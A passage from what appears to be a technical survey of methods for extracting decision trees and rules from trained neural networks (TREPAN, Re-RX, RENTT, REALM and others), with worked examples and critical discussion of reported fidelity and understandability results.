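Both trees agree with the network on all eight inputs. But if the user allows only three tests, the greedy tree agrees on only six or seven inputs, depending on how the program breaks ties. The test on x2 looks worthless at first because x2 only determines which of the other variables matters. PedC5.0 failed on the XOR task for the same reason.

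### The network as an oracle

Tree learners also run short of data. If a program splits 303 patients evenly four times, each group has about 19 left, too few for choosing the next test reliably. TREPAN solves this by generating new cases and labelling them with the network. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle, because the program only submits cases and receives answers. It never looks at the weights or the hidden units. The algorithm works as follows:

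1. Replace the true answer of every training case with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf with the highest priority.
4. Generate new cases that would reach this leaf, until it has at least 1,000 cases including the training cases, and label them with the network.
5. Choose an M-of-N test that separates the answers well, and split the leaf by it.
6. Close each new leaf whose cases almost certainly all have the same answer.
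7. Return to step 3, unless every leaf is closed or the tree has reached its size limit.

The priority in step 3 is

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here is measured only on those cases. The priority is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% has a priority of 0.04. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. Splitting a leaf can raise the tree's overall fidelity by at most the leaf's priority, and the next test may raise it by much less.

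In the example network, the test on x1 is one source of the ties because it produces two leaves with the same priority, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The order of expansion matters only because the tree stops growing early. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007) point out in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* that the order makes hardly any difference once a tree is fully grown and pruned.

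In step 5, the program finds the best test on a single input, then tries to extend it. It can add a condition and leave M unchanged, turning "at least 2 of {a, b}" into "at least 2 of {a, b, c}", or raise M as well, which gives "at least 3 of {a, b, c}". It keeps changes that improve the score. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, refined this search by following two candidates at once and rejecting changes that don't split the cases in a significantly different way.

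On the example network, extending x1 to "at least 2 of {x1, x2}" raises the gain from 0.189 to 0.311. A tree that starts with this test and then checks x3 and x2 has four leaves, as few as the tree that starts with x2. But several other pairs have the same gain, and some lead to larger trees. The shortest continuation would be "at least 2 of {x3, not x2}", which would give three leaves and match the network's formula. TREPAN does not allow it, because no input may appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path. Without this restriction, generating a case that satisfies every test on the way to a leaf could be very difficult.

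### Generating realistic cases

TREPAN draws each input from its distribution in the training data. For a discrete input, it uses the observed frequencies. For a continuous input, it places a narrow Gaussian curve on each observed value and draws from the average of these curves.

Because the program draws each input value separately, it can produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. The training data contains no such people, so the network's answers about them may be arbitrary, and the tree can waste tests on reproducing those answers. Craven reduces the problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training cases that reach a particular part of the tree, and using the new estimates only if they differ significantly from those higher up. He also suggests using real unlabeled cases, such as unclassified DNA sequences, which the network can label as easily as artificial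 ones.

M-of-N tests complicate the sampling. In one of Craven's examples, x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 is true half the time. To reach a certain leaf, a case must have x1 above 0.4 and satisfy at least one of two conditions, "x1 is below 0.6" and "x2 is true". When x1 is above 0.4, these conditions hold with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, respectively. The program picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5, and draws the remaining values at random.

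This does not give the correct joint distribution, although Craven claims it does. In his example, both conditions hold in 40% of the generated cases instead of the correct 25%. The program could avoid the distortion by drawing cases freely and discarding those that fail the tests, although this would take longer when few cases pass.

### When to stop

A leaf closes once the program has seen enough cases there without a single exception. The number it needs is

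n = z² × (1 − ε) / ε

where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. For at most 5% exceptions with 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and n is 52. A single exception keeps the leaf open.

The user also limits the number of tests in the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15, and Craven later allowed 31. In the later version, the program sets some training cases aside, measures the fidelity of every intermediate tree on them, and returns the one with the highest fidelity. A final step merges neighbouring leaves that give the same answer, which shrinks the tree without changing its predictions.

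### Results for TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. The promoter data set was larger and harder than the 106 sequences used for KBANN. Each network had at most one hidden layer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others because each task has only two possible answers, so when the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right.

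| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Network's mistakes repeated by TREPAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 90 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 40 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 58 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data alone, and the difference was significant on every task except promoters. On heart disease and voting, TREPAN's trees also reproduced most of the network's mistakes. But the promoter tree, like the rules MofN extracted from KBANN's networks, correctly classified most of the examples the network got wrong, so it agreed with the true answers more often than with the network.

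Craven and Shavlik did not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks. A tree grown without the network would agree with it on many cases because both are usually right, so it is unclear how much of TREPAN's fidelity comes from using the network as an oracle.

| Task | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 | Conditions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
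| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees always have fewer tests than C4.5's, but an M-of-N test contains several conditions. By number of conditions, only TREPAN's protein-coding trees are clearly smaller, and its promoter trees are about twice as large as C4.5's.

In his thesis, Craven raised the minimum number of cases per leaf to 10,000 and allowed larger trees. Fidelity rose on all four tasks, reaching 96.8% on voting and 89.1% on promoters. But the promoter trees now averaged 105.5 conditions in about 12 tests, which is a lot to read for a gain of 3.4 points.

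The thesis added two tasks. In one, predicting the stress in English words, TREPAN's trees were less accurate (83.9%) than those of a program that learned M-of-N trees directly from the data (85.3%). Craven attributes this largely to the size limit on TREPAN's trees, which averaged 26 tests, against 137 for the other program's. He selected all six tasks because networks did better on them than tree learners, so the results don't show that extracting trees from a network generally gives better trees.

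The other new task was to diagnose faults in telephone lines. The oracle was a group of 20 networks that voted on each diagnosis, with about 940 units and 10,800 weights and biases in total. TREPAN summarised each group in a tree that had fewer than ten tests on average and agreed with the group on 89.3% of test cases. A method that analyses individual units would have had to work through all 20 networks and then combine the results.

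Because TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, people have adapted it to other kinds of models and problems. *X-TREPAN* (2015) is a variant for multi-class and regression problems. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) extracts trees from classifiers based on the language model BERT, with gender bias as its case study. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that the tree will, with high probability, rarely disagree with the classifier.

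### Formulas in the leaves

A leaf in TREPAN gives the same output for every case that reaches it, so the tree needs many tests to follow the boundary when the network's output depends on a weighted sum of inputs. Dancey and colleagues instead put a logistic regression model in each leaf. The model converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, much like a single sigmoid unit.

The program ExLMT labels real and generated cases with the network, as TREPAN does. It fits a logistic model to all of them, splits the cases by a test on one input, and refines a separate copy of the model on each side. Each leaf's model therefore starts from the model fitted higher up the tree and adjusts to local differences.

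Dancey and colleagues compared ExLMT with C4.5 and with ExTree, their earlier extraction method, which uses ordinary leaves. ExLMT's trees were the most accurate on all 12 public data sets, and on seven their accuracy was within one percentage point of the network's. ExLMT's fidelity was also significantly higher overall. But on two simple data sets, irises and zoo animals, C4.5's trees agreed with the network more often than ExLMT's did, even though C4.5 does not use the network.

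For predicting diabetes, C4.5 produced a tree with 25 nodes and ExLMT one with seven. Four of the seven are leaves with a formula. For patients with a plasma glucose level above 139, the formula is

score for "no diabetes" = 15.49 − 0.13 × pregnancies − 0.08 × glucose + 0.04 × blood pressure − 0.02 × skin thickness − 0.13 × body mass index − 2.49 × family history

A rise of 10 in glucose lowers the score by 0.8, about as much as a rise of 6 in body mass index. High blood pressure raises the score, which a doctor might find odd. Its weight may be positive only because the formula already accounts for related measurements such as body mass, so a reader can't interpret it on its own. Dancey and colleagues consider this formula at least as clear as the 23-node subtree C4.5 grew for patients with high glucose, but acknowledge that it is a matter of opinion whether ExLMT's trees are easier to understand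 overall.

### Re-RX: discrete inputs first

Re-RX, short for Recursive-Rule Extraction, makes more use of the network's structure. It prunes the network before extracting rules, and the pruning determines which inputs the rules can mention. Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2008), in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, designed it for data that combine discrete inputs, such as employment status, with continuous ones, such as income. NeuroRule had required its users to divide continuous inputs into intervals first. This cuts the input space into boxes and can reduce accuracy. Re-RX leaves the continuous inputs whole and saves them for last:

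1. Train a network on all the inputs and prune it.
2. Grow a tree using only the discrete inputs that remain, and turn its branches into rules.
3. Keep every rule that makes few errors or covers few cases.
4. For each of the other rules, take the cases it covers and train a new network on them, leaving out the discrete inputs the rule already uses. Then repeat the procedure from the pruning onwards.
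5. When no discrete inputs are left, separate the cases by a linear condition on the continuous ones.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past applicants and wants to refine any rule that covers at least 50 of them and is wrong more than 10% of the time. The first tree might give these rules:

| Rule | Applicants | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IF not employed THEN refuse | 200 | 3 |
| IF employed AND owns a home THEN approve | 500 | 4 |
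| IF employed AND does not own a home THEN approve | 300 | 30 |

Only the third rule needs refining. The program trains a new network on those 300 applicants, and because both discrete inputs are already in the rule, it separates them by income and repayments. The result might be:

IF employed AND does not own a home AND income − 3 × repayments > 5,000 THEN approve

A loan officer can read the yes-or-no conditions first and has at most one weighted sum to calculate at the end. But one linear condition can't express a more complicated pattern in the continuous inputs, such as approving people with middling incomes and refusing those with very low or very high ones, so the rules lose some of the network's accuracy when the answer depends on such a pattern. The fixed order can also make the rules longer. If income matters most, it may have to appear at the end of many rules, whereas an ordinary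 tree could test it once at the top.

Because of the recursion, some rules also describe a later network instead of the original. In the example, the third rule summarises the network trained on 300 applicants, and the original network may classify some of those applicants differently. Anyone who still uses the original network therefore has to measure the final rules' fidelity to it.

Later versions of Re-RX change individual steps. Continuous Re-RX allows both discrete and continuous inputs in the trees, another version uses J48graft as the tree learner, and a third combines three networks. Researchers have tested the Re-RX family mainly on credit-risk data, which usually include both kinds of input, and where lenders need to explain their decisions.

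### Adding an expert's vocabulary

When several tests separate the cases almost equally well, a program can prefer the one that people will understand best. This requires knowledge from outside the data. *Concept Tree* (2019) uses groups of related variables, such as "labour market", that an expert defines or a program derives from correlations. In one example, eight of the nine variables in an ordinary TREPAN tree belonged to the labour-market group, which a reader could easily miss in a list of technical names. The grouped trees were about as accurate and faithful as TREPAN's, but *Concept Tree* did not test whether people understood them better.

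Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, did run such a test. Their version of TREPAN uses an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records which concepts are special cases of others. In their loan ontology, "male" and "female" are kinds of "gender", and "gender" is a kind of "quality". They assume that people find general concepts easier to understand, and they measure how specific a concept is by

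information content = 1 − log(number of concepts it includes) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The count includes the concept itself and an empty concept that is part of every other. A small excerpt from the loan ontology has 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" includes two of them, which gives an information content of 0.73. "Entity" includes 12, which gives 0.03 (the paper has 0.04). The program then multiplies the information gain of each test:

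adjusted gain = (1 − information content) × information gain

"Gender" includes four concepts and has an information content of 0.46, so a test on gender keeps 54% of its gain. A test on a concept as specific as "loan applicant" keeps 27%. If the gender test has a gain of 0.10 and the other test has a gain of 0.19, the adjusted gains are 0.054 and 0.051, so the program chooses gender even though the other test separates the network's answers better.

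An input missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of 0, so the tree can't use it. In a later account of the work, *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues mention that their loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education. The tree therefore can't use an applicant's credit history, even if the network relies on it heavily.

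### Do people understand these trees better?

The researchers recruited 63 participants for the study from among students, friends and acquaintances. The participants were unusually well educated (28 had a doctorate), and 47 already knew something about decision trees. One group of 34 worked with trees about loans and the other 29 with trees about heart disease. Each group saw six trees, one from each program at each of three sizes, without knowing which program had made them.

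In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a case, such as whether the bank would lend to a man with two children and a certain income. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example, that education affects a man's eligibility. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Measure | TREPAN | TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers (%) | 87 | 94 |
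| | Time (s) | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| | Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers (%) | 78 | 90 |
| | Time (s) | 35.9 | 26.6 |
| | Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The ontology trees were also slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage remained when Confalonieri and colleagues allowed for this.

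The 2021 paper adds two tasks. In one, participants compared two trees of the same size side by side and found the ontology tree easier, at least for small and medium trees. In the other, they wrote down what a rejected applicant could do to get a different decision, and their answers were closer to correct when they used an ontology tree.

This is better evidence than most extraction methods have, but it comes from only six pairs of trees. Everyone in a group saw the same trees, and the statistical analysis accounts for differences between people but not for differences between trees. Solving this would require more trees from more networks, not more participants. The study also can't separate the effect of preferring general concepts from the effect of excluding inputs that the ontology lacks.

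The ontology tree seems only slightly less faithful to the network than the ordinary TREPAN tree. Fidelity fell from 92.7% to 92.6% on the loan data and from 89.2% to 88.2% on the heart data. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.8% on the loan data and from 82.4% to 80.9% on the heart data. The heart figures are inconsistent, however. Confalonieri and colleagues report that the network is right on 94.65% of cases and that the ordinary tree agrees with it on 89.23%. If both figures cover the same cases, the ordinary tree must be right on at least 83.9%, but they give 82.4%. The ontology tree's figures have the same problem, so fidelity and accuracy may have been measured on different test cases.

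The tasks tested whether people could follow a tree, which is possible even if the tree describes the network badly. Among the small loan trees, the ontology tree begins with gender because "gender" is a more general concept than "is married" or "is self-employed". A reader would naturally conclude that gender is the most important factor in the network's decisions, when it may be at the top only because of its generality. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest using their method to find bias in a model, but an auditor would first have to check whether the network's answers change with the applicant's gender.

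## Trees that reproduce a network exactly

Unlike most trees from TREPAN and Re-RX, a tree that branches on the state of every hidden unit can match the network exactly if the activation functions consist of straight pieces. ReLU has two such pieces, a flat one for negative sums and a sloping one for positive sums. The clipped function ψ has three.

### One formula per activation pattern

An activation pattern records which piece of its activation function each hidden unit is using for a given input. Here a unit is on if its output is above 0. As in *NN2Rules*, each unit is linear on each piece and the next layer adds up the results, so all inputs with the same pattern share one linear formula.

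The example network never reaches the top piece of ψ, and its output unit's sum is never negative, so the tree only has to test whether each hidden unit is on. h1 is on when x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and h2 is on when x3 is greater than x2. Testing one unit and then the other gives a tree with four leaves. The last column gives the share of inputs that reach each leaf if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

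| x1 + x2 > 1? | x3 > x2? | Output y | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1/6 |
| yes | no | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | x3 − x2 | 1/3 |
| yes | yes | x1 + x3 − 1 | 1/6 |

The input (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) passes both tests, and the last formula gives 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) passes only the first, and its formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Both values equal the network's. The last leaf's formula omits x2 because h1 adds it and h2 subtracts it, so a small change in x2 makes no difference when both units are on. This is hard to see in the weights.

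In a deeper network, a later unit's test depends on the branch. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(2·h1 − h2 − 0.5). If both first-layer units are on, its sum is 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x3 − x2) − 0.5, or 2x1 + 3x2 − x3 − 2.5. If only h1 is on, the sum is 2x1 + 2x2 − 2.5. If h1 is off, the sum is always negative, so the tree needs no test. The new unit therefore splits only two of the four leaves, and the tree has six leaves instead of eight.

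### The first exact conversions

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, presented two algorithms for ReLU classifiers. EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree) goes through the hidden layers as described above and preserves the network's decision boundaries. Extended C-Net uses the C5 tree learner to grow a tree from the last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to translate the rules back to the inputs. In their experiments, EC-DT was more faithful to the network and Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees.

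Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extended the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks. One demonstration used a network with four hidden units, trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its activation function was the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Four units with two states each give 16 leaves, but most of these are impossible, since x can't be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing the impossible ones leaves five:

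| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the ranges are lopsided, so the network has not learned that x² is symmetrical, and that the network must become inaccurate far from 0. At x = 5, for instance, it gives 14.5 instead of 25. The formulas also show that its output is negative for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, although x² is never negative.

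*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) recursively builds a tree from a ReLU network with a single linear or logistic output unit, and proves that the two always give the same output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree, but notes that finding and storing all the regions remains difficult.

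### RENTT: building only the branches that data reach

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, address that challenge with RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). For each pattern, the program computes effective weights, which apply directly to the network's inputs:

effective weights of a layer = its own weights × slopes of the units below × effective weights of the layer below

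In the example network, the weights and bias of h1 are (1, 1, 0 | −1), and those of h2 are (0, −1, 1 | 0). The output unit adds the two hidden units, so when both are on, the effective weights and bias are (1, 0, 1 | −1), which represent x1 + x3 − 1. When h2 is off, its slope is 0, so its weights and bias drop out of the sum.

Aytekin's derivation describes each piece of an activation function by its slope alone, which is enough for ReLU and leaky ReLU. It fails for the top piece of ψ, which is the constant 1, because that piece has slope 0 and the derivation would turn an output of 1 into 0. Monke and colleagues fix this by adding an offset for each piece.

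RENTT then builds the tree one layer at a time:

1. Run all the available cases through the layer and record the patterns that occur.
2. Add branches for those patterns and no others.
3. Compute the effective weights for each new branch, which provide the tests for the next layer.
4. Repeat until the last hidden layer, then store the output formula in each leaf.

A tree built this way can't have more leaves than there are cases. Twelve hidden ReLU units have 4,096 conceivable on/off patterns, but 150 cases can produce at most 150 of them.

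Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification data sets, varying the number of hidden units, n.

| | EC-DT | RENTT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of running time | n^18.9 to n^19.0 | n^1.3 to n^1.5 |
| Growth of memory use | n^8.6 to n^8.7 | n^1.7 to n^1.9 |
| Projected time for 10,000 units | over 10^57 seconds | 3 to 30 minutes |
| Projected memory for 10,000 units | over 10^23 GB | 31 to 630 GB |

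The projections for EC-DT are unreliable because it ran out of memory on fairly small networks, and Monke and colleagues extended the fitted curve from there. If the time doubled with each added unit, the exponent measured at around 27 units would also be 19, but 10,000 units would take far longer than the table shows. RENTT has a real advantage either way, although 630 GB is more memory than most computers have.

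The trees RENTT produced vary enormously in size:

| Data set | Cases | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 12 | 68 |
| Iris | 150 | 12 | 114 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 12 | 159 |
| Diabetes (classification) | 768 | 12 | 169 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The tree for the forest-cover network, which predicts forest type from map data, has about 13 nodes for every case in the data set.

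### Where exactness ends

RENTT's trees have the same accuracy as the networks on every data set, but this follows from how the program builds them. The program uses both the training and the test cases to decide which branches to include, so no case can reach a missing branch.

A new case may need a branch that the tree lacks. Suppose the available data for the example network included no case with both hidden units on. The tree would then lack its fourth leaf and have no answer for (0.8, 0.6, 0.9). Monke and colleagues suggest adding such branches when they are needed, which means keeping the original network to compute them. A tree that left out only the patterns that no input could produce would be exact everywhere, but it would take much more time and memory.

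Smooth activation functions cause a different problem. Aytekin claims that any activation function has an equivalent tree, because a smooth curve can be treated as infinitely many straight pieces, but acknowledges that a single unit then needs infinitely many branches. In practice, building the tree requires replacing the curve with a few straight pieces, so the tree describes the altered network exactly and the original only approximately. More pieces improve the approximation but enlarge the tree. With two pieces per unit, 20 units have up to about a million combinations of pieces, and with five, up to about 95 trillion.

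A tree can still reproduce the network exactly if the output unit has a sigmoid, because the leaf can store the weighted sum and apply the sigmoid afterwards. If the network's answer is "yes" when the sigmoid exceeds 0.5, it is enough to check whether the sum is positive.

### Width, depth and the number of patterns

Many conceivable patterns are geometrically impossible. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and 20 planes can cut three-dimensional space into at most 1,351 pieces, far fewer than the million patterns of 20 on-or-off units. For deeper ReLU networks, Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, cite an upper bound that grows in proportion to

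(width of the widest layer)^(number of inputs × number of hidden layers)

With three inputs and 20 units per layer, the bound is on the order of 8,000 for one layer and 64 million for two. Doubling the width of a single layer multiplies the bound by eight, while adding a second layer of the same width squares it.

A network can be much smaller than its tree because the branches share weights, a saving that is lost when the tree is written out as separate branches. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this sharing by training a special kind of network to represent an oblique tree, in which M units can represent 2^M leaves. Their method predicted molecular properties better than other ways of training oblique trees.

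Converting a convolutional network to a tree takes especially many tests. A filter can be on in one place and off in another, so the tree needs a test for every position, and a three-by-three filter has 676 positions in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Max pooling adds more tests, because the tree must compare the values in each area. Monke and colleagues prove that the conversion works for such networks, but their program handles only fully connected ones.

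### What a reader gains from an exact tree

People consider decision trees readable because they assume a tree is shallow enough for the values of a few features to explain each decision, as Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) state in *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*. The forest-cover tree is too deep for that. Its network has 54 inputs, 96 hidden units and seven classes. One complete path through the tree has 96 tests, each with up to 54 weights and a constant, followed by seven formulas of the same length. Explaining one prediction can therefore take 5,665 numbers, while the whole network has only 5,831 weights and biases.

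An exact tree can obscure even a simple function. Monke and colleagues trained a network on y = 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, which it learned almost perfectly. The resulting tree has 48 nodes, although one equation is enough to describe the function. The tree reproduces how the network happens to split the computation among its units, and much of that split is irrelevant to the result.

An explanation can be shortened to the smallest part of a case that guarantees the decision. The example network outputs "yes" for (0.8, 0.6, 0.9). If x1 and x3 keep their values, the tree's formulas give at least 0.7 for every possible x2, so "x1 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.9" is a sufficient reason. Neither value is enough alone. Carbonnel and colleagues study how hard it is to find such a reason in trees whose tests involve several features. For some kinds of test, a program can find one efficiently. For others the problem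 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Reading importance from the leaves

Monke and colleagues accept that their trees are too complex to understand directly, so they summarise them by how much each input matters. They distinguish an input's effect, which is its effective weight in a leaf, from its contribution, which is that weight times the input's value. For the input values (0.8, 0.6, 0.9), the effects are 1, 0 and 1, and the contributions are 0.8, 0 and 0.9. Adding the contributions to the leaf's constant of −1 gives the output of 0.7.

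They compared these contributions with those from two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of a case. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output and its average output and divides it among the inputs. On a network trained to compute the absolute value of x, RENTT recovered the correct weights of −1 and 1, and SHAP's results differed only by a constant. LIME's values depended on its settings. On the four regression data sets, RENTT's contributions differed from those of LIME, SHAP and a third method, BreakDown, by 153% to 549% of their typical size. On classification, the differences ranged from 1,696% to 10,379%.

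Monke and colleagues call their own values the ground truth and conclude that the other methods fail. The weights in a leaf are certainly correct, but "contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose y = 4x and x averages 0.5. When x = 0.5, RENTT gives x a contribution of 2 because it measures from 0, while SHAP gives it 0 because it measures from the average. In addition, RENTT's weights in classification describe the score before the final sigmoid or softmax. If the other methods explained the resulting probabilities, as they usually do, a large difference in scale is unavoidable.

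Another of their tests applied LIME and SHAP to both the network and its tree. The results should match, since the two models are supposed to be equivalent, but on several classification data sets they differed by more than 200%. Monke and colleagues attribute the differences to the explanation methods. But these methods change the inputs, and an altered input can easily have a pattern for which RENTT built no branch, so the tree and the network may not be equivalent on the inputs the test used.

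One can explain a single case without the tree by running it through the network, noting its pattern and computing the effective weights directly. The tree adds the boundaries of each region and the other cases in it. Summaries across regions are less exact than the leaves. For the absolute value of x, the effects of −1 and 1 average to 0 if there is one region on each side of 0, although x is the only input. The global averages also give every region equal weight, so a leaf with one case counts as much as a leaf with a thousand.

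### Merging patterns into regimes

REALM, which Cheng, Na and Li published in September 2026, reduces the number of regions instead. They note that a trained network may have a nearly unique pattern for each case, which makes explanations hard to compare. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original deep network. A single layer has far fewer patterns.
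2. Record each case's pattern in the student as a string of 0s and 1s, and group similar patterns into a small number of regimes.
3. Fit one linear model per regime, with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards 0.
4. Fit a further model, the explanatory gate, that predicts from the inputs which regime a case belongs to.

The grouping depends on the distance between a pattern and the centre of a regime:

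distance = average over the units of c × (s − μ)²

Here s is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and μ is the regime's typical value for that unit. The constant c is 1 for a unit that is off and larger for a unit that is on. If c is 2 for units that are on and a regime's centre is 1100, the pattern 1000 is at distance ¼ and 1110 is at distance ½, although each differs from the centre in only one place. Each prediction is a weighted average of the linear models, and the program sharpens the weights as it trains, so that only the nearest few regimes contribute.

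The result is a handful of formulas and an account of when each applies, but it doesn't reproduce the network exactly. In the example network, no single linear formula covers both of the leaves x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 + x3 − 1, so merging them introduces error. The student also only approximates the original network, and the gate only approximates the assignment to regimes. The linear models are trained to predict the labels rather than to match the student's output, so even accurate ones don't necessarily describe what the network does. For images, their inputs are features learned by convolutional layers, and someone would still have to interpret those features.

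Cheng and colleagues report that REALM's accuracy is competitive with a similar method on six data sets, and with common interpretable models on tabular data. A method that matches other simplified models can still be less accurate than the original network. In a mathematical analysis of an idealised case, they find that adding regimes can improve the approximation but also make it easier for a small change in the input to move a case into another regime, where it gets a different explanation. In a variant, the gate itself assigns cases to regimes, which removes one of the approximations, and accuracy was about the same.

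### Editing the tree and training it again

The conversion also works in reverse, which lets a person supply knowledge as a tree. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that every decision tree has an exactly equivalent three-layer network. Suppose a person believes that a house is expensive if its living area is above 150 square metres, or if it is smaller but has a quality grade above 7. Let a be 1 if the area test holds and g be 1 if the grade test holds, and let both be 0 otherwise. The first layer computes a and g, and the second has one unit for each leaf:

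| Leaf | On when | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| large | a > 0.5 | expensive |
| small, high grade | g − a > 0.5 | expensive |
| small, low grade | −a − g > −0.5 | cheap |

Exactly one of these units is on for any house, and the output layer gives the answer of the corresponding leaf. The units jump from off to on, so their slope is 0 almost everywhere and gradient descent can't adjust the thresholds. A trainable version needs smoother units, which match the tree only approximately.

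*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system built around this idea. It can show a user a tree that approximates a trained network, or turn a tree the user has written into an equivalent network. It can then train that network on data and return an improved tree. The user chooses whether the improvement only adjusts thresholds or also rearranges the tests.

The researchers based the features on a preliminary study in which 14 students and others recruited at a university wrote rules to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers gave them more accurate rules as a guide, but most preferred rules that made sense to them. One said that concentrating on accuracy led to illogical choices. Participants often had trouble choosing thresholds, such as what counts as a normal resting blood pressure, and some abandoned their rules after several rounds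 of editing.

The main study had 43 participants and compared CoExplain with a version that only displayed explanations and one that allowed editing without help from the program. Participants understood the model better with either editable version than with the display-only one, and the model agreed more closely with their knowledge. CoExplain required fewer edits and less time than manual editing, and participants generally found it easier to use. Its rules were nearly as accurate as the best available and stayed fairly close to what people had first written.

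Making a model agree more closely with a user improves it only if the user is right, and the preliminary study gives some reason to doubt that. A doctor who edits a heart-disease tree may correct an error or add a mistaken belief, so the edited model still needs testing on patients whose diagnosis is known.

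## Checking whether an extracted rule is true of the network

High fidelity on test cases is good evidence that the rules match the network on similar cases, but only a proof can show that they match it on every input. A computer can sometimes find such a proof.

### What 980 matches out of 1,000 show

Consider this rule for the example network from the introduction:

IF x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 THEN yes, OTHERWISE no

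Suppose an extracted rule agrees with the network on 980 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases. With 95% confidence, its true fidelity on cases from the same source is between about 96.9% and 98.7%. The rule is therefore fairly reliable if it is applied only to such cases.

All 20 disagreements occur because the rule ignores h2, which adds to the output only when x3 is greater than x2. The 98% figure doesn't show this. On all other inputs, the rule matches the network exactly. If the inputs with x3 greater than x2 cover their range evenly, the rule is wrong on a third of them, always giving "no" where the network gives "yes". A sample with only 60 such inputs in 1,000 therefore produces about 20 disagreements. If x3 later exceeds x2 in half of all cases, fidelity falls to 83%.

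A rule with a perfect score can still be wrong about inputs missing from the sample. If a certain kind of input makes up one case in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Odense and d'Avila Garcez define a rule's error on any chosen set of inputs, not only the network's test set, so a researcher can add unusual inputs, but only of the kinds they think of.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured such a drop on Californian house prices, using a linear formula instead of rules. The formula imitated a network trained on the middle 80% of incomes, and within that range it accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. Outside it, the figure was 29% for the lowest tenth of incomes and again about 65% for the highest tenth. The score from the middle range did not indicate which of these groups the formula would imitate poorly.

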